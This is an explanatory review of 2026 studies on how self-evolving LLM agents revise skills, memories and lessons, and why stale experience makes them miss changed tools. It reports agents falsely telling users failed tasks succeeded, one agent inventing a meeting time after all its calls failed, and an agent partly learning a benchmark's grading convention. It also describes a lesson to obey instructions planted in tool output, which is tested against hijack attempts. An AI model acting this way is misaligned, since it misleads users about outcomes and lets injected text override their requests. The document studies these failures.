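| Method | Gain on similar tasks | Gain on shifted tasks | Retention loss relative to baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| SkillBoost | 1.60 | 0.54 | −0.21 |
| Trace2Skill | 0.82 | 0.29 | −0.48 |
| SkillOpt | 0.76 | −0.27 | 0.53 |
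| SkillGrad | 0.56 | −0.38 | −0.22 |
| Single-Evidence Memory | −0.46 | −0.17 | −0.31 |

SkillBoost's score fell by 1.24 points when the researchers switched off its instructions, so its gains seem to come from them. SkillOpt edits a single document and saves an edit if it raises the average score on past episodes. SkillOpt's agents did better than the baseline in familiar conditions but worse after conditions changed, as if they had learned details of those past episodes.

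The retention figures partly reflect chance. The baseline has no notes to forget, so chance must explain why its score fell between K2 and K5 in 23.6% of tests. SkillOpt's score fell slightly less often, in 20.8% of tests, but its average loss was larger (1.45 against 0.93), so its problem was a small number of severe losses.

Single-Evidence Memory needs only one episode to create or replace a rule, which may explain why it both revises quickly and transfers badly. In one published sequence with Kimi-K3, the agent made 0.35% in an episode and recorded that selling 15–20% of its holdings was profitable. Another agent made exactly the same return in that episode without completing a trade, so the profit almost certainly came from holding the asset while its price rose, not from selling. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026) describes a similar mistake in a game about combining gems. After one combination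 failed, a system called EvoTest instructed its agent not to test other combinations it had never tried.

### How far to trust the rankings

The main results have no uncertainty intervals, and no revision effect was statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. The order of methods in the revision table is therefore not evidence that any method revises better than another. The main results also have only one figure per method, with no breakdown by model.

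Two smaller experiments show how much the results can vary. In one, the researchers gave agents the same five episodes in three orders. SkillOpt's gain was +5.6 in the original order, −3.9 in reverse and +0.9 in a third order, while SkillBoost's was −0.2, +5.9 and +0.6. In the other, they ran one set of SkillBoost instructions 50 times with Qwen3.8-Max on two held-out episodes. It beat the baseline in 43 runs on the similar task but did worse in 48 runs on the shifted task, although SkillBoost's average gain on shifted tasks was positive. Averages over many sequences vary less, but a user who deploys one agent will see the results of only one sequence.

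### Good drafts that the agents did not keep

Lin and colleagues also tested every draft, including the ones the agents had rejected, on held-out episodes. In an experiment with a simpler updating method, they increased the number of drafts per update from one to four. The best draft improved by 0.50 points, but about a third of that gain was lost because the agent did not always save the best draft. Performance on shifted tasks fell by 1.46 points.

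The agents chose badly because tests on past episodes predicted held-out performance poorly, agreeing with it only about 56% of the time. Stricter rules for saving a draft halved the share of harmful updates, from 12.4% to 6.2%, but raised the share of missed improvements from 0% to 16.5%. The stricter rules mostly made the agent save less often, without making it better at recognizing a good draft.

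### Switching tools within a task

EvoPathBench allows revision only between episodes, but an agent may also need to change its approach in the middle of a task. Psychologists test this ability in people with the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test. The player has to work out from feedback whether to match cards by shape, colour or number. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) uses a version for language models in which the rule changes after five correct matches in a row.

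*Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) replaced the cards with tools. An agent arranged meetings over 90 turns and had three groups of equivalent tools for finding a free time. Only one group worked at a time, and the others returned only a failure message. After turn 15, the working group changed without warning from A to B. After turn 40, it changed to C, which had never worked, in some runs and stayed B in the control runs. Ye ran each model 16 times in a harness called Hermes Agent.

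| Model | Turns completed, B still works | Turns completed, switch to C | Share of calls to C after the switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 87% | 25% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 94% | 66% | 40% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 100% | 60% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 80% | 39% | 23% |

GPT-5.5 completed most turns because it usually tried several groups, including the one that worked. Claude Opus 4.8 did the same in a smaller test of six runs and completed 99% of turns. Trying several groups requires extra calls, but it is a reasonable precaution when any tool might fail without warning.

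The other models failed for different reasons. DeepSeek had settled on group B in 12 of its 16 runs, and whenever it failed to try group C in those runs, it went back to B. MiMo had settled on B in only two runs, so its main difficulty was finding a working rule. In one run, DeepSeek used only group A long after that group had stopped working. When every call failed, it wrote "All failed" and proposed a meeting time from a tool meant for comparing time zones.

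Ye then added an instruction to reuse whichever tool had just succeeded and to switch groups after a failure. Ye scored each model by taking the share of its calls that went to the working group after each change and multiplying these shares together, so shares of 50% after two changes give 0.25. GPT-5.5's score rose from 0.14 to 0.86 and DeepSeek's from 0.38 to 0.74, while MiMo and Gemini barely improved. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek could follow a good switching policy, but they did not adopt one without the instruction. A clearer error message saying that the tool was temporarily unavailable made almost no difference to either model, though Ye tested this in only a few runs.

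Training may help agents adapt where instructions don't. In *When Successful Strategies Fail*, Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) found that command-line agents often saw evidence of a change but didn't work out its cause. Training the agents on changed tasks improved their performance on new ones.

### Newer models and hidden rules

*AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The agent had to choose among four actions in settings such as healthcare and finance, where a hidden rule determined which factors mattered. It could invent test cases to investigate the rule. Partway through, without warning, one factor stopped mattering, another took its place, and a third began to have the opposite effect.

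Six of the eight models had learned enough for the change to hurt them. Their scores immediately fell by an average of 26.9 points, on a scale where random choices score 0 and perfect choices score 100. By the end, they were still 7 to 19 points below their earlier level. Forcing the agents to run more test cases did not improve their scores.

The agents noticed the new factor more easily than the reversed one, possibly because a reversal leaves the list of relevant factors unchanged, so an agent has to question something it thinks it already knows. In 17.7% of episodes, they identified the replacement but missed the reversal, while the opposite happened in 4.1%.

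### A history of dead ends

An agent's record of failed work may also make it less likely to change direction. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, tested this with questions about invented people and organizations. One question asked which organization the curator of the Norwick Trials had founded. To find the answer, an agent had to search for the delegation that had supplied the curator. Searches about the organizing committee led to an unrelated company.

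Before the agent began, the researchers put ten invented searches along the wrong route into its context and presented them as the agent's own work. The agent could then make 12 calls itself. For comparison, other runs began with no history or with ten searches on unrelated topics, in the same format and of about the same length. The researchers counted a switch if at least one new search returned mostly documents from the productive route.

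Qwen3-Next-80B switched in 100% of runs with no history, 87% with the unrelated history and 23.5% with the dead-end history. The length of the history therefore explains 13 points of the drop, and its content explains the other 63.5 (95% interval 55 to 70). The effect of content was much weaker in most other models. In seven of them, it reduced switching by between 3.6 points (GPT-5.6 Luna) and 17.4 points (GLM-5), with Claude Opus 5 at 15. MiniMax M2.5 always switched.

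Xiao and Yu based the experiment on the sunk cost fallacy, the tendency to continue with something because of the effort already put into it. People show this tendency in the fishing game that Molinaro and colleagues adapted. Models with the same tendency should have persisted more with their own work than with someone else's. The researchers described identical searches as either the agent's own or a previous assistant's, and found no significant difference in persistence for any model. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) also found no sunk cost effect in gpt-oss-120B's responses to written scenarios.

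A simpler explanation is that models tend to continue the pattern of searches already in their context. The prompt also told the agent to continue from where it had left off, so it may have persisted partly because it was following instructions. Either way, a harness could probably reduce the problem by removing the failed searches from the context and keeping only a note of what they had ruled out, but Xiao and Yu did not test this.

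## How experience stops agents from checking a changed tool

A user asks an agent to schedule a meeting with Frank and Paul. The agent calls the calendar's tool for creating events and puts their names in a field called "attendees", and the calendar service stores the event correctly. The service then renames the field to "guests". When the user asks for a "Security Review" with Grace and Erin, the agent receives a tool definition that lists "guests", but it writes "attendees" again. The service accepts the call, ignores the unrecognized field, and stores an event with no participants. The agent tells the user that it has scheduled the event.

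This was a run of DeepSeek-V4-Flash in *Experience Rot*, a study published in November 2026 by researchers at the University of Chicago, eBay and the University of Florida. Without the earlier task, the same model used "guests" and succeeded. The calendar agent got the same reply as for a correct call, whereas the trading agents in EvoPathBench could see their returns when a rule stopped working.

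### The experiment

The researchers built a calendar, a task list and a mail client, each in two versions that differed in one detail. Agents used them through tools whose definitions followed the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to outside services. The main results cover seven changes.

| Change | One version | Other version | Can the tool definition show it? |
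|---|---|---|---|
| Field name | attendees | guests | Yes |
| Structure | End time | Duration in minutes | Yes |
| Allowed values | urgent to low | p0 to p3 | Yes |
| Priority | 1 is highest | 4 is highest | No |
| Weekday | 0 is Monday | 0 is Sunday | No |
| Month | 1 is January | 0 is January | No |
| Unit of duration | Minutes | Seconds | No |

None of the changes produced an error message. An agent could discover a change by searching the documentation before calling the service, or by reading back what the service had stored after the call. The stored values were shown in plain words such as "Highest" or "Tuesday".

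All agents faced the same final tasks. Agents with no experience started with these tasks, while the others first completed a similar task, either on the same version of the tool (valid experience) or on the other version (outdated experience). An earlier task counted only if the agent had done it correctly, and every change was tested in both directions, from each version to the other. The two experienced groups therefore differed only in which version they had learned to use.

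Complete documentation explained the fields, the values and their meanings. Incomplete documentation stated only, for example, that priority is a number from 1 to 4. When the documentation was incomplete, the earlier request included which number meant the highest priority in the agent's version of the tool, but the final request did not.

Six models ran 12,624 episodes. The researchers excluded 136, nearly all because the agent never completed the earlier task. They registered their predictions and analysis in advance for most conditions with complete documentation, but not for those with incomplete documentation. Every registered prediction about the direction of an effect held.

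### What experience gained and lost

The table shows how often agents succeeded at the final task and how often they searched the documentation before first trying to change anything.

| Condition | Success, no experience | Success, valid | Success, outdated | Searched, no experience | Searched, outdated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete documentation | 63% | 100% | 23% | 35% | 1% |
| Complete: only the documentation lists the fields or values | 100% | 100% | 26% | 100% | 1% |
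| Complete: the tool definition lists them too | 100% | 100% | 49% | 25% | 6% |
| Complete: a number changes its meaning | 88% | 100% | 42% | 70% | 0% |

The fall from 63% to 23% with incomplete documentation is partly due to the experiment's design. Novices had to guess what a number meant, and about half of their guesses were right because the experiment included every change in both directions. Agents with outdated experience had a rule that was always wrong. They all followed it on their first call, and searching the documentation could not have corrected it. Those that succeeded repaired the result afterwards. Novices seem to have repaired their wrong guesses about as often, roughly one time in five.

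The results with complete documentation are better evidence about monitoring because the agents could have found the right answer before they acted. Novices usually found it, but experienced agents hardly ever looked for it.

Experience both helped and harmed the agents by letting them copy a call that had worked. With incomplete documentation, valid experience reduced the average number of model calls per task from 5.1 to 3.1, and the agents no longer had to guess. Skipping the search for a working call is efficient as long as the tool stays the same, but it also removes the agent's chance to notice a change in time. Nothing in the agents' reasoning suggested that they could tell whether the tool had changed. With complete documentation, 69% of novices that wrote anything before their first call planned to check the documentation, compared with 6% of agents with valid experience and 9% with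 outdated experience. About a quarter of each experienced group referred to the earlier task instead.

Fewer searches are only part of the explanation. In the calendar tasks where the tool definition listed the current fields, novices rarely searched either (7%), because they could read the fields in the definition. Experienced agents received the same definition but often didn't use it. In one run, GLM-5.3-Flash noticed that the definition no longer listed the duration field and used the field anyway: "The tool accepted duration_minutes before. I'll do the same." The researchers compare this behaviour to the Einstellung effect in people but don't claim that the cause is the same.

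Although agents with experience had stopped checking before they acted, they still checked afterwards about as often as agents without experience. When the documentation was incomplete, agents read back the stored result in 33% of runs without experience, 32% with valid experience and 30% with outdated experience.

### Which agents recovered

Reading back the result made a large difference. When the definition showed the change or a number changed its meaning, 94 of the 97 runs that made the old call and then read back the result succeeded. Of the 184 runs that made the old call and didn't read back the result, 183 failed. The models differed greatly in how often they read back the result.

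| Model | Read back the result, complete documentation | Success with outdated experience, complete documentation | Success with outdated experience, incomplete documentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 53% | 70% | 40% |
| Inkling | 0% | 38% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0% | 35% | 0% |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 23% | 25% | 2% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 0% | 5% | 1% |

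Qwen3.8-Flash was no more careful than the others before calling the tool, and it used the old form of the call in 88% of these runs. It recovered because it always checked the result. Inkling and DeepSeek never checked the result, so they succeeded only when their first call happened to use the current form.

With complete documentation, agents ended 347 of 348 failed runs with outdated experience by reporting that they had done the task. With incomplete documentation, they did so in 405 of 438. The service had returned a message accepting the call, and the agents treated that acknowledgement as proof of the result, so their reports don't show that they concealed a failure.

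Stronger models also make false reports when their tools haven't changed. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined customer-service tasks attempted by eight models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. Among the tasks they failed, agents claimed success on 45% of airline tasks and 47% of retail tasks, but only 3% of telecom tasks, where a simulated customer could check the result. The telecom tasks may differ in other ways, so the customer's check may not be the reason. Other models did poorly when asked to judge success from the transcripts. Their AUROC never exceeded 0.65, partly because they took confident closing messages as evidence of success.

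### Conversations, notes and skills

In the main experiment, the agent could do the final task without remembering anything. Agents usually keep memories because they need them, so the researchers also tested final tasks that depended on the earlier one. For example, the user might introduce two people as "my review panel" in the first request and ask for a meeting with the panel in the second.

The stored experience took four forms: the conversation, a memory file that the agent wrote for later sessions, the three entries from that file that best matched the new request, and a skill (a reusable script with a note).

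| Form of memory | Success, valid | Success, outdated | Searched documentation, outdated | First call used the old form, outdated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 100% | 47% | 2% | 83% |
| Memory file | 99% | 72% | 24% | 37% |
| Retrieved entries | 96% | 76% | 34% | 27% |
| Skill and note | 91% | 61% | 27% | 71% |

Agents without experience of the earlier task completed 3% to 10% of these tasks. Even outdated experience was much better than none, so deleting old memories would have been a bad fix. Agents with that experience nearly always remembered the right people or other details, but often sent them in a format the service no longer accepted.

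Notes may have done less harm than conversations because they left out some of the old call. Only 60% to 73% of the memory files recorded the old field or value, compared with 92% of the notes that came with a skill. The researchers did not test this explanation. Shorter memories also aren't always safer. In *The World Won't Stay Still*, Li, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave agents either full records or summaries from earlier versions of a set of tools. Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded more often with the full records and less often with the summaries. Most models made fewer tool calls with either kind of memory but did not succeed more often.

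More practice made the problem worse. With outdated experience, the success rate was 46% after one similar task in the conversation, 33% after three and 26% after ten. The share of agents that searched the documentation fell from 4% to zero.

### Warnings, instructions and read-back

The researchers then tried to make agents with outdated experience check the tool again. They added text either to the system prompt, which stays in place for the whole conversation, or to the message containing the final request.

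| Addition | Success, complete documentation | Model calls | Success, incomplete documentation | Model calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46% | 4.0 | 23% | 4.8 |
| Version number and notice of an update | 50% | 3.9 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Instruction to read the documentation, in the system prompt | 29% | 4.0 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Same instruction, with the request | 99% | 3.7 | 25% | 5.1 |
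| Every call returns what the service stored | 79% | 4.6 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Instruction to read back and correct the result | 91% | 6.5 | 69% | 10.6 |

Announcing the update barely helped. The instruction in the system prompt made things worse, raising the share of first calls in the old form from 80% to 96%. During the earlier task, 98% of agents searched the documentation, but only 4% searched again for the final one, perhaps because they thought they had already followed the instruction. By then the conversation contained the old documentation as well as the old call.

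The same instruction made every agent search when it was placed with the request. Searching almost eliminated the failures when the documentation contained the answer, but barely reduced them when it didn't. When no tool had changed, the instruction raised the average number of model calls from 2.9 to 3.6 and the amount of text the model had to read by 40%. If a tool had changed in one task out of 100, the instruction would require about 115 extra model calls for each failure it prevented. Those calls are worthwhile for a large payment, but not for a calendar entry that the user will look at anyway.

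Telling agents to read back the result was the only remedy that worked with both kinds of documentation. Agents usually still made the old call first, then saw the error and corrected it. They needed 6.5 and 10.6 calls, more than twice the 2.9 and 3.1 that agents with valid experience needed, but much of the extra work went into repairs. The instruction might add only about one call on unchanged tools, since the agent would have nothing to correct, but the researchers did not test this.

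Agents did not always fix the errors they saw. When the documentation was incomplete, all agents told to read back the stored result did so and 90% tried again, but only 69% succeeded. They could see that the priority was wrong but had to find the right number by trial and error. When every call returned the stored result automatically, 59 of the 77 remaining failures involved an agent that received a record showing the wrong result and made no further attempt to correct it.

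### Histories that researchers write themselves

Studies of agent memory often use a history the researchers wrote, because it is cheaper and easier to control than letting each agent gain its own. *Experience Rot* tested whether this matters by replacing the agent's earlier task with one the researchers had written. In one version, the agent in the written task read back the stored result after its call. In the other, it only reported that it was done.

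| Earlier task | Agents that read back the final result | Success with outdated experience |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's own | 30% | 46% |
| Written by researchers, with a check | 84% | 88% |
| Written by researchers, without a check | 17% | 58% |

Agents copied the check as well as the call. The old call still failed, but the check revealed the failure, so the agents could correct it. A study that happened to include the check would have found that outdated experience reduced success by 11 percentage points, even though the agents' own experience reduced it by 54.

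The check doesn't explain the whole difference, because agents with the unchecked history read back less often than agents with their own history but succeeded more often. Something else about an agent's own work, perhaps its reasoning or its exact wording, may make the agent more likely to repeat a call.

Other results from invented histories may therefore depend on working habits that the researchers unintentionally included or left out. For example, Xiao and Yu's dead-end searches might have had a different effect if the invented agent had occasionally stopped to question its route.

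A history can also contain no working habits. In *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*, Nakayashiki (2026) gave agents, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 models, six one-line memories. One warned against repeating a discount, but a newer record had withdrawn that warning. When the agents could look up the sources of only two memories, they checked the warning's source about a fifth of the time, and roughly three-quarters of their decisions followed the outdated warning. When they could look up four sources, they checked that one 89% of the time.

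Those agents could make only a limited number of checks, and when they were allowed more, they usually made the right one. The agents in *Experience Rot* could make up to 16 model calls per task but used about four on average, so the call limit can't explain why they made so few checks.

### How closely this resembles real use

Real services do fail silently. *SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested commercial services from 27 vendors with deliberately altered requests. When a request broke a rule stated only in a written description, the service gave no error in 44 of 61 cases. When software could check the rule automatically, all 111 faulty requests produced an error, but the platform used to reach the services caught 110 of them. In a separate check, four of five services ignored a field that their definition did not list. The services were not a random sample, and the researchers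 are affiliated with the platform's company.

These results make some of the changes in *Experience Rot* more realistic than others. If a tool's definition allows only p0 to p3, an ordinary automatic check would reject "urgent", and the agent would learn that something had changed. Such a check can't catch a reversed priority scale, because 1 is a valid number in both versions. In the to-do service Todoist, for example, priority 1 is already the highest in some interfaces and the lowest in others.

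Tools also change often, though usually not in ways that make every old call fail. *MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) traced the published versions of 515 MCP servers, the programs that offer tools to agents. The latest versions had modified 32.5% of the original tools and dropped another 22.1%. The paper then tested agents on simulated changes designed to keep old calls working, which makes remembering those calls less risky. Adding a memory module to GPT-5.4 raised its score on the changed tools from 6.24 to 6.71 out of 10.

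None of the six models in *Experience Rot* is from the Claude, GPT or Gemini families, so the size of the effect in the strongest models of December 2026 is unknown. Muse Glimmer is a small model for agents that run on a user's own computer, according to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026). Inkling's developer says Inkling isn't the strongest model available, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). But greater ability may not prevent the problem. MiniMax advertises M3 as frontier-level on agentic work, yet when the documentation was complete, M3 had the lowest success rate of the six.

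The agents also ran in a very simple harness that did not require them to check their work. Many deployed agents have a harness with built-in verification steps, which could matter more than the choice of model. When the researchers told MiniMax-M3 to read back its results, its success rate with outdated experience and complete documentation rose from 5% to 81%.

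## Testing a lesson before an agent keeps it

The calendar agents' note that participants belong in the "attendees" field was correct, but no part of the harness tested how widely it applied. Most agents that learn from experience store lessons without such a test. *Reflexion* (Shinn, Cassano and colleagues, 2023) introduced the usual method. After a poor attempt, a language model reads the record and the result, writes a short reflection on what went wrong, and receives that reflection as context when it tries again. A bad reflection does limited damage if the agent only uses it to retry one task. Later systems reuse such notes on new tasks, where an agent may follow a bad note hundreds of times.

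In *When Should Agents Remember?* (November 2026), Tang, Gao and colleagues propose testing each lesson before storing it. Their method, falsification-gated self-evolution, temporarily applies the lesson to tasks where it should help and to tasks chosen to show where it does harm.

### One lesson with three effects

The researchers first let an agent write lessons freely and measured what each one did. Suppose the expenses agent writes "convert every amount to euros before adding". The lesson should help with other exports that mix currencies. It will do harm if an export has a currency column but lists amounts already in euros. It may also make the agent fail tasks it used to get right, such as counting receipts, if it starts converting figures there too.

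For each group of tasks, the effect of a lesson is

effect = average of (score with the lesson − score without it).

Many lessons helped on similar tasks but hurt performance on tasks just outside their proper scope. Broad lessons did more harm than specific ones, both on those tasks and on tasks the agent had already solved. Keeping only the lessons that improved the original episode did not solve the problem, and errors built up as the agent stored more lessons. But many harmful lessons contained a sound rule that was stated too broadly, and adding a condition removed much of the harm while keeping much of the benefit.

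### How the gate works

After an episode, a model proposes up to three lessons. Each has four parts: when it applies, the change in behaviour, the expected effect, and a verifier (an automatic check, such as a test of a database's contents). The harness then collects tasks for three tests and runs the agent on them with and without the lesson.

| Test | Tasks | Number | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
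| Gain | New tasks that meet the lesson's condition | 8 | Average score rises by at least 3 points |
| Falsification | Tasks likely to expose a lesson that is too broad | 16 | Lesson fails on at most 5% |
| Regression | Tasks the agent already solves | 16 | Average loss is at most 1 point |

The falsification tasks include cases near the edge of the lesson's condition, cases that resemble the original but fall outside it, and decoys that look right but need different behaviour. A lesson fails one of these tasks if the score drops at all or the expected effect does not appear.

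The harness stores a lesson that passes all three tests. If a lesson is useful but fails on tasks that a narrower condition could exclude, a program narrows the condition once and retests the lesson on a rebuilt set of tasks. The harness rejects all other lessons.

One failure in 16 is 6.25%, so in practice a lesson must pass every falsification task. Even a perfect result is modest evidence, because a lesson that would fail 17% of such tasks still has about a 5% chance of passing 16 in a row. It would take 59 straight passes to be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below 5%. Tang and colleagues prove a guarantee for a stricter gate that allows for this uncertainty, but their main gate uses the observed rates. The guarantee also covers only the kinds of task the harness generates, which may differ from those an agent meets in use.

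### A calendar rule on trial

In AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate simulated apps, one agent learned to edit an existing calendar event instead of creating a new one whenever a request mentioned "reschedule". This lesson raised the average score on similar tasks by 10.4 points. But it failed on three of the 16 falsification tasks, because it also applied when the user wanted a second event, a cancellation or only a different reminder. It also lowered the score by 2.7 points on tasks the agent could already solve.

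The program then searched for a narrower condition, and the best available one excluded all three failures and only about 7% of the tasks on which the rule had been safe. The new version of the rule applies only when exactly one event matches and the user explicitly asks to change its time. Its gain was smaller, at 7.6 points, but it failed on none of the 16 new falsification tasks and lowered performance on old ones by 0.8 points, so the harness stored it.

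Another lesson told the agent to follow urgent instructions that appeared in a tool's output without checking them against the user's request. It improved scores on several of the tasks it was meant for, but failed on five of 16 falsification tasks, which included attempts to hijack the agent with planted instructions. No narrower condition separated the cases where the lesson helped from those where it failed, and the harness rejected the lesson, though a test that measured only improvement could have accepted it.

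### What the tests contributed

The agent met 78.8% of its goals in AppWorld, compared with 68.2% for Agentic Context Engineering, the playbook system, with both using DeepSeek-V3.1. Of its stored lessons, 3.6% later did harm, compared with 7.9%. Its lead was smaller with GPT-4o on WebArena, a set of tasks on realistic websites, where it scored 39.2% and the best rival scored 36.7%. Tang and colleagues list Reflexion among their comparison methods but give no score for it in the main results, so the size of any improvement over the original method is unknown. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and their weights stayed fixed.

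The researchers also removed one part of the method at a time.

| Version | WebArena success | AppWorld goals met | Stored lessons that did harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 39.8% | 78.8% | 3.6% |
| Lessons without the four-part structure | 35.6% | 72.9% | 11.3% |
| No falsification tasks | 37.4% | 75.8% | 10.6% |
| A language model judges instead of the verifiers | 36.7% | 74.1% | 9.4% |
| No regression tasks | 38.2% | 76.9% | 8.1% |
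| No monitoring after storage | 39.0% | 77.2% | 6.5% |
| No narrowing | 37.1% | 75.4% | 4.4% |

Writing lessons in a structured form mattered most, perhaps because a lesson without a stated condition is hard to test or switch off. Narrowing contributed more to success than to safety, because it let the agent keep lessons that the harness would otherwise have rejected. Replacing the verifiers with a language model's judgement was nearly as harmful as leaving out the falsification tasks.

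In one run, the harness stored 104 of 380 proposed lessons. It rejected another 101 that had passed the test for gain but failed 23% of falsification tasks on average. The stored lessons failed 1.28% on average. That would be impossible if each had to pass all 16 tasks, so the run must have used other settings or rescored the lessons later.

Testing lessons takes many model calls. Running 40 tasks with and without a lesson takes 80 runs, or 240 for three lessons. If each run needs ten model calls, testing one lesson takes 800. Tang and colleagues report about 78,000 calls for all their web experiments, which would be enough to test fewer than 100 lessons, with none left for the final tests. They probably used far fewer tasks per lesson than the default or reused many results, so the stated settings are a poor guide to the number of calls needed.

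### If a stored rule becomes false

The harness continues to monitor a lesson after storing it. Each time the agent uses the lesson, the harness updates a violation score:

new score = ρ × old score + (1 − ρ) × violation,

where violation is 1 if the expected effect did not appear or the task score was too low, and 0 otherwise. The harness stops using the lesson once its score exceeds 0.10. If ρ is 0.9, a lesson with a clean record reaches 0.10 after one violation and 0.19 after a second, which removes it.

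This could withdraw the expenses agent's conversion rule after the accounting system changed, if a verifier detected the wrong totals. If a service silently ignores an old field, the verifier would have to read back the stored event to catch the error. The agent would still need a replacement rule, which would also have to pass the gate. A correct new rule may fail the regression tasks if they run in a saved copy of the old service, much as the limit on worse results blocked good drafts in EvoPathBench. Tang and colleagues did not test the gate on a deliberately false rule.

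### When more memory makes an agent worse

The gate takes its lessons from single episodes, which can mislead even when the agent succeeds. *Hippo* (Song, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a GitLab task that asked which of a user's projects had more than 100 stars. The correct answer was none. An early version of the paper's system turned this into advice to answer "N/A" if no project passed the threshold. On three related tasks that did have matching projects, the agent followed the advice and failed all 24 attempts. A later version wrote a lesson about opening the user's projects, sorting them by stars and checking the counts, and all 24 attempts succeeded. The researchers had changed two parts of the system between versions, so the example does not show which change helped.

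Hippo makes eight attempts at each task with the same memory. A judge, which is the same model in another role, looks for failures and for successes that came from bad reasoning. The model reflects on each of these, then compares all eight attempts to write one candidate lesson. Another call compares the candidate with similar lessons in memory. It can discard a duplicate, or replace an old lesson with a new one that states when each piece of advice applies. It doesn't reword any other lesson.

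This consolidation matters more as memory grows. GPT-5.6 Sol worked through 450 programming tasks in a fixed order, and the researchers regularly tested it on the first 50 tasks and on 50 it had never seen. Agent Workflow Memory and ReasoningBank, which do not consolidate lessons in this way, helped at first, but agents using them later did worse on both sets than an agent with no memory. After 400 tasks, Hippo succeeded on 86% of the early tasks and 82% of the unseen ones, 24 and 22 percentage points above the better of those two methods on each set. Hippo held 83 lessons by then, compared with 270 and 665 for the other two methods. A version of Hippo that only added lessons scored 72% on the early tasks and 66% on the unseen ones.

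Song and colleagues suggest that useful lessons became harder to retrieve among so many others, and that agents kept following bad ones. The evidence comes from one sequence of tasks, but a separate WebArena experiment had a similar result.

| Memory | WebArena success |
|---|---|
| None | 64.2% |
| Summarize each attempt separately, only add | 61.3% |
| Compare attempts, only add | 70.1% |
| Compare attempts, freely rewrite old lessons | 54.6% |
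| Compare attempts, add and delete (Hippo) | 72.9% |

Lessons drawn from comparing attempts helped even when none were ever removed, so only adding lessons is not always harmful. Freely rewriting the lessons was much worse than having no memory.

Some of the WebArena improvement depends on feedback that a deployed agent would not have. The judge had access to the reference answers, so its diagnoses could reveal how the benchmark grades answers. In one case, all eight attempts to total a user's spending on food failed, partly because the expected total included a share of the shipping. The resulting lesson was to add shipping. On a later question about home decorations, eight attempts without memory answered $260.69 and failed, while eight with the lesson answered $265.69 and succeeded, partly because the agent had learned the benchmark's accounting convention. On SWE-bench Verified, however,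 the judge had access to neither the official results nor the correct repairs, and Hippo still raised GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate from 81.5% to 88.5%. This result is better evidence that a strong model can learn from its own assessment of its work.

On WebArena, Hippo cost $2.17 per task, 12% more than the agent without memory. Both made eight attempts at every task, so someone who needs each task done once would have to pay for seven extra attempts to learn the same lessons.

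### Improving how an agent learns

An agent can also revise the instructions it follows when it writes lessons. *Learning from Revision Consequences* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) points out that such revisions are hard to judge. If an agent adopts new instructions and then discovers good skills, the instructions may have helped, or the agent may have started from a favourable position.

Their method, HMED, returns to the point where the problem arose. It restores the skills, history and task context that the agent had then, and runs the search for new skills once with the old instructions and once with the revised ones. It does the same from a second starting point and calculates

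advantage = average of (improvement with revised instructions − improvement with old ones).

The agent adopts the revision if the advantage is positive. Either way, HMED records what prompted the revision, what it changed and what followed. The agent receives this record when it next revises its instructions.

In one run in ALFWorld, the simulated household, a search that began with a score of 0.80 stayed there with the old instructions and reached 0.84 with the new ones. From the second starting point, neither version improved the score. The agent adopted the new instructions. Scores in this run moved in steps of 0.04, so that decision may have depended on one task out of 25. The agent's next revision included a rule for what to do after a "small positive" improvement of up to 0.05.

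The replays often disagreed with the ordinary way of judging a revision, which is based only on the outcome of the search that used it. Where both methods gave a clear result, they disagreed in 15 of 33 cases in ALFWorld and 18 of 24 in ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science tasks. Short replays are noisy too, so the replay was not necessarily right each time.

With Qwen3-32B, HMED reached a 54.1% success rate in ALFWorld, compared with 51.5% for MetaSkill-Evolve, an earlier method that revises its instructions without replays. When Feng and colleagues kept the replays but withheld the records from later revisions, HMED's success rate fell to 49.3%. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from learning what earlier revisions had done, since choosing between revisions was not enough on its own.

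The evidence for transfer to new tasks is weak. The researchers froze the final instructions, emptied the library of skills and restarted the agent on new ALFWorld tasks. HMED scored 1.2 points higher than MetaSkill-Evolve with one model and 0.6 points higher with the other. The published scores are consistent with a test of 67 tasks, in which case both leads amount to less than one task.

In Meta-TTL, from *Learning to Learn-at-Test-Time* (2026), a model reads what happened in an agent's attempt at a task and writes guidance for the next attempt. An evolutionary search, run in advance, tries different instructions for that model and keeps those that lead to the most improvement over a series of attempts. The instructions it found worked better than hand-written ones in text adventures and web tasks, including kinds of tasks that the search had not used. HMED tests a revision against the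 problem that prompted it, while Meta-TTL selects instructions by how well they work across many tasks.

### Protecting old abilities

Learning can also damage what an agent already does well. Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?*, published in May, looked for this damage in four places where agents store what they learn: workflows, libraries of skills, memory and weights. In each, they compared ordinary learning with a version that penalizes changes to whatever supported earlier abilities:

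total cost = errors on new tasks + λ × disruption to earlier abilities.

A larger λ protects old abilities more strongly and leaves less room for new ones. For weights, the disruption is

½ × sum of F × (new weight − old weight)²,

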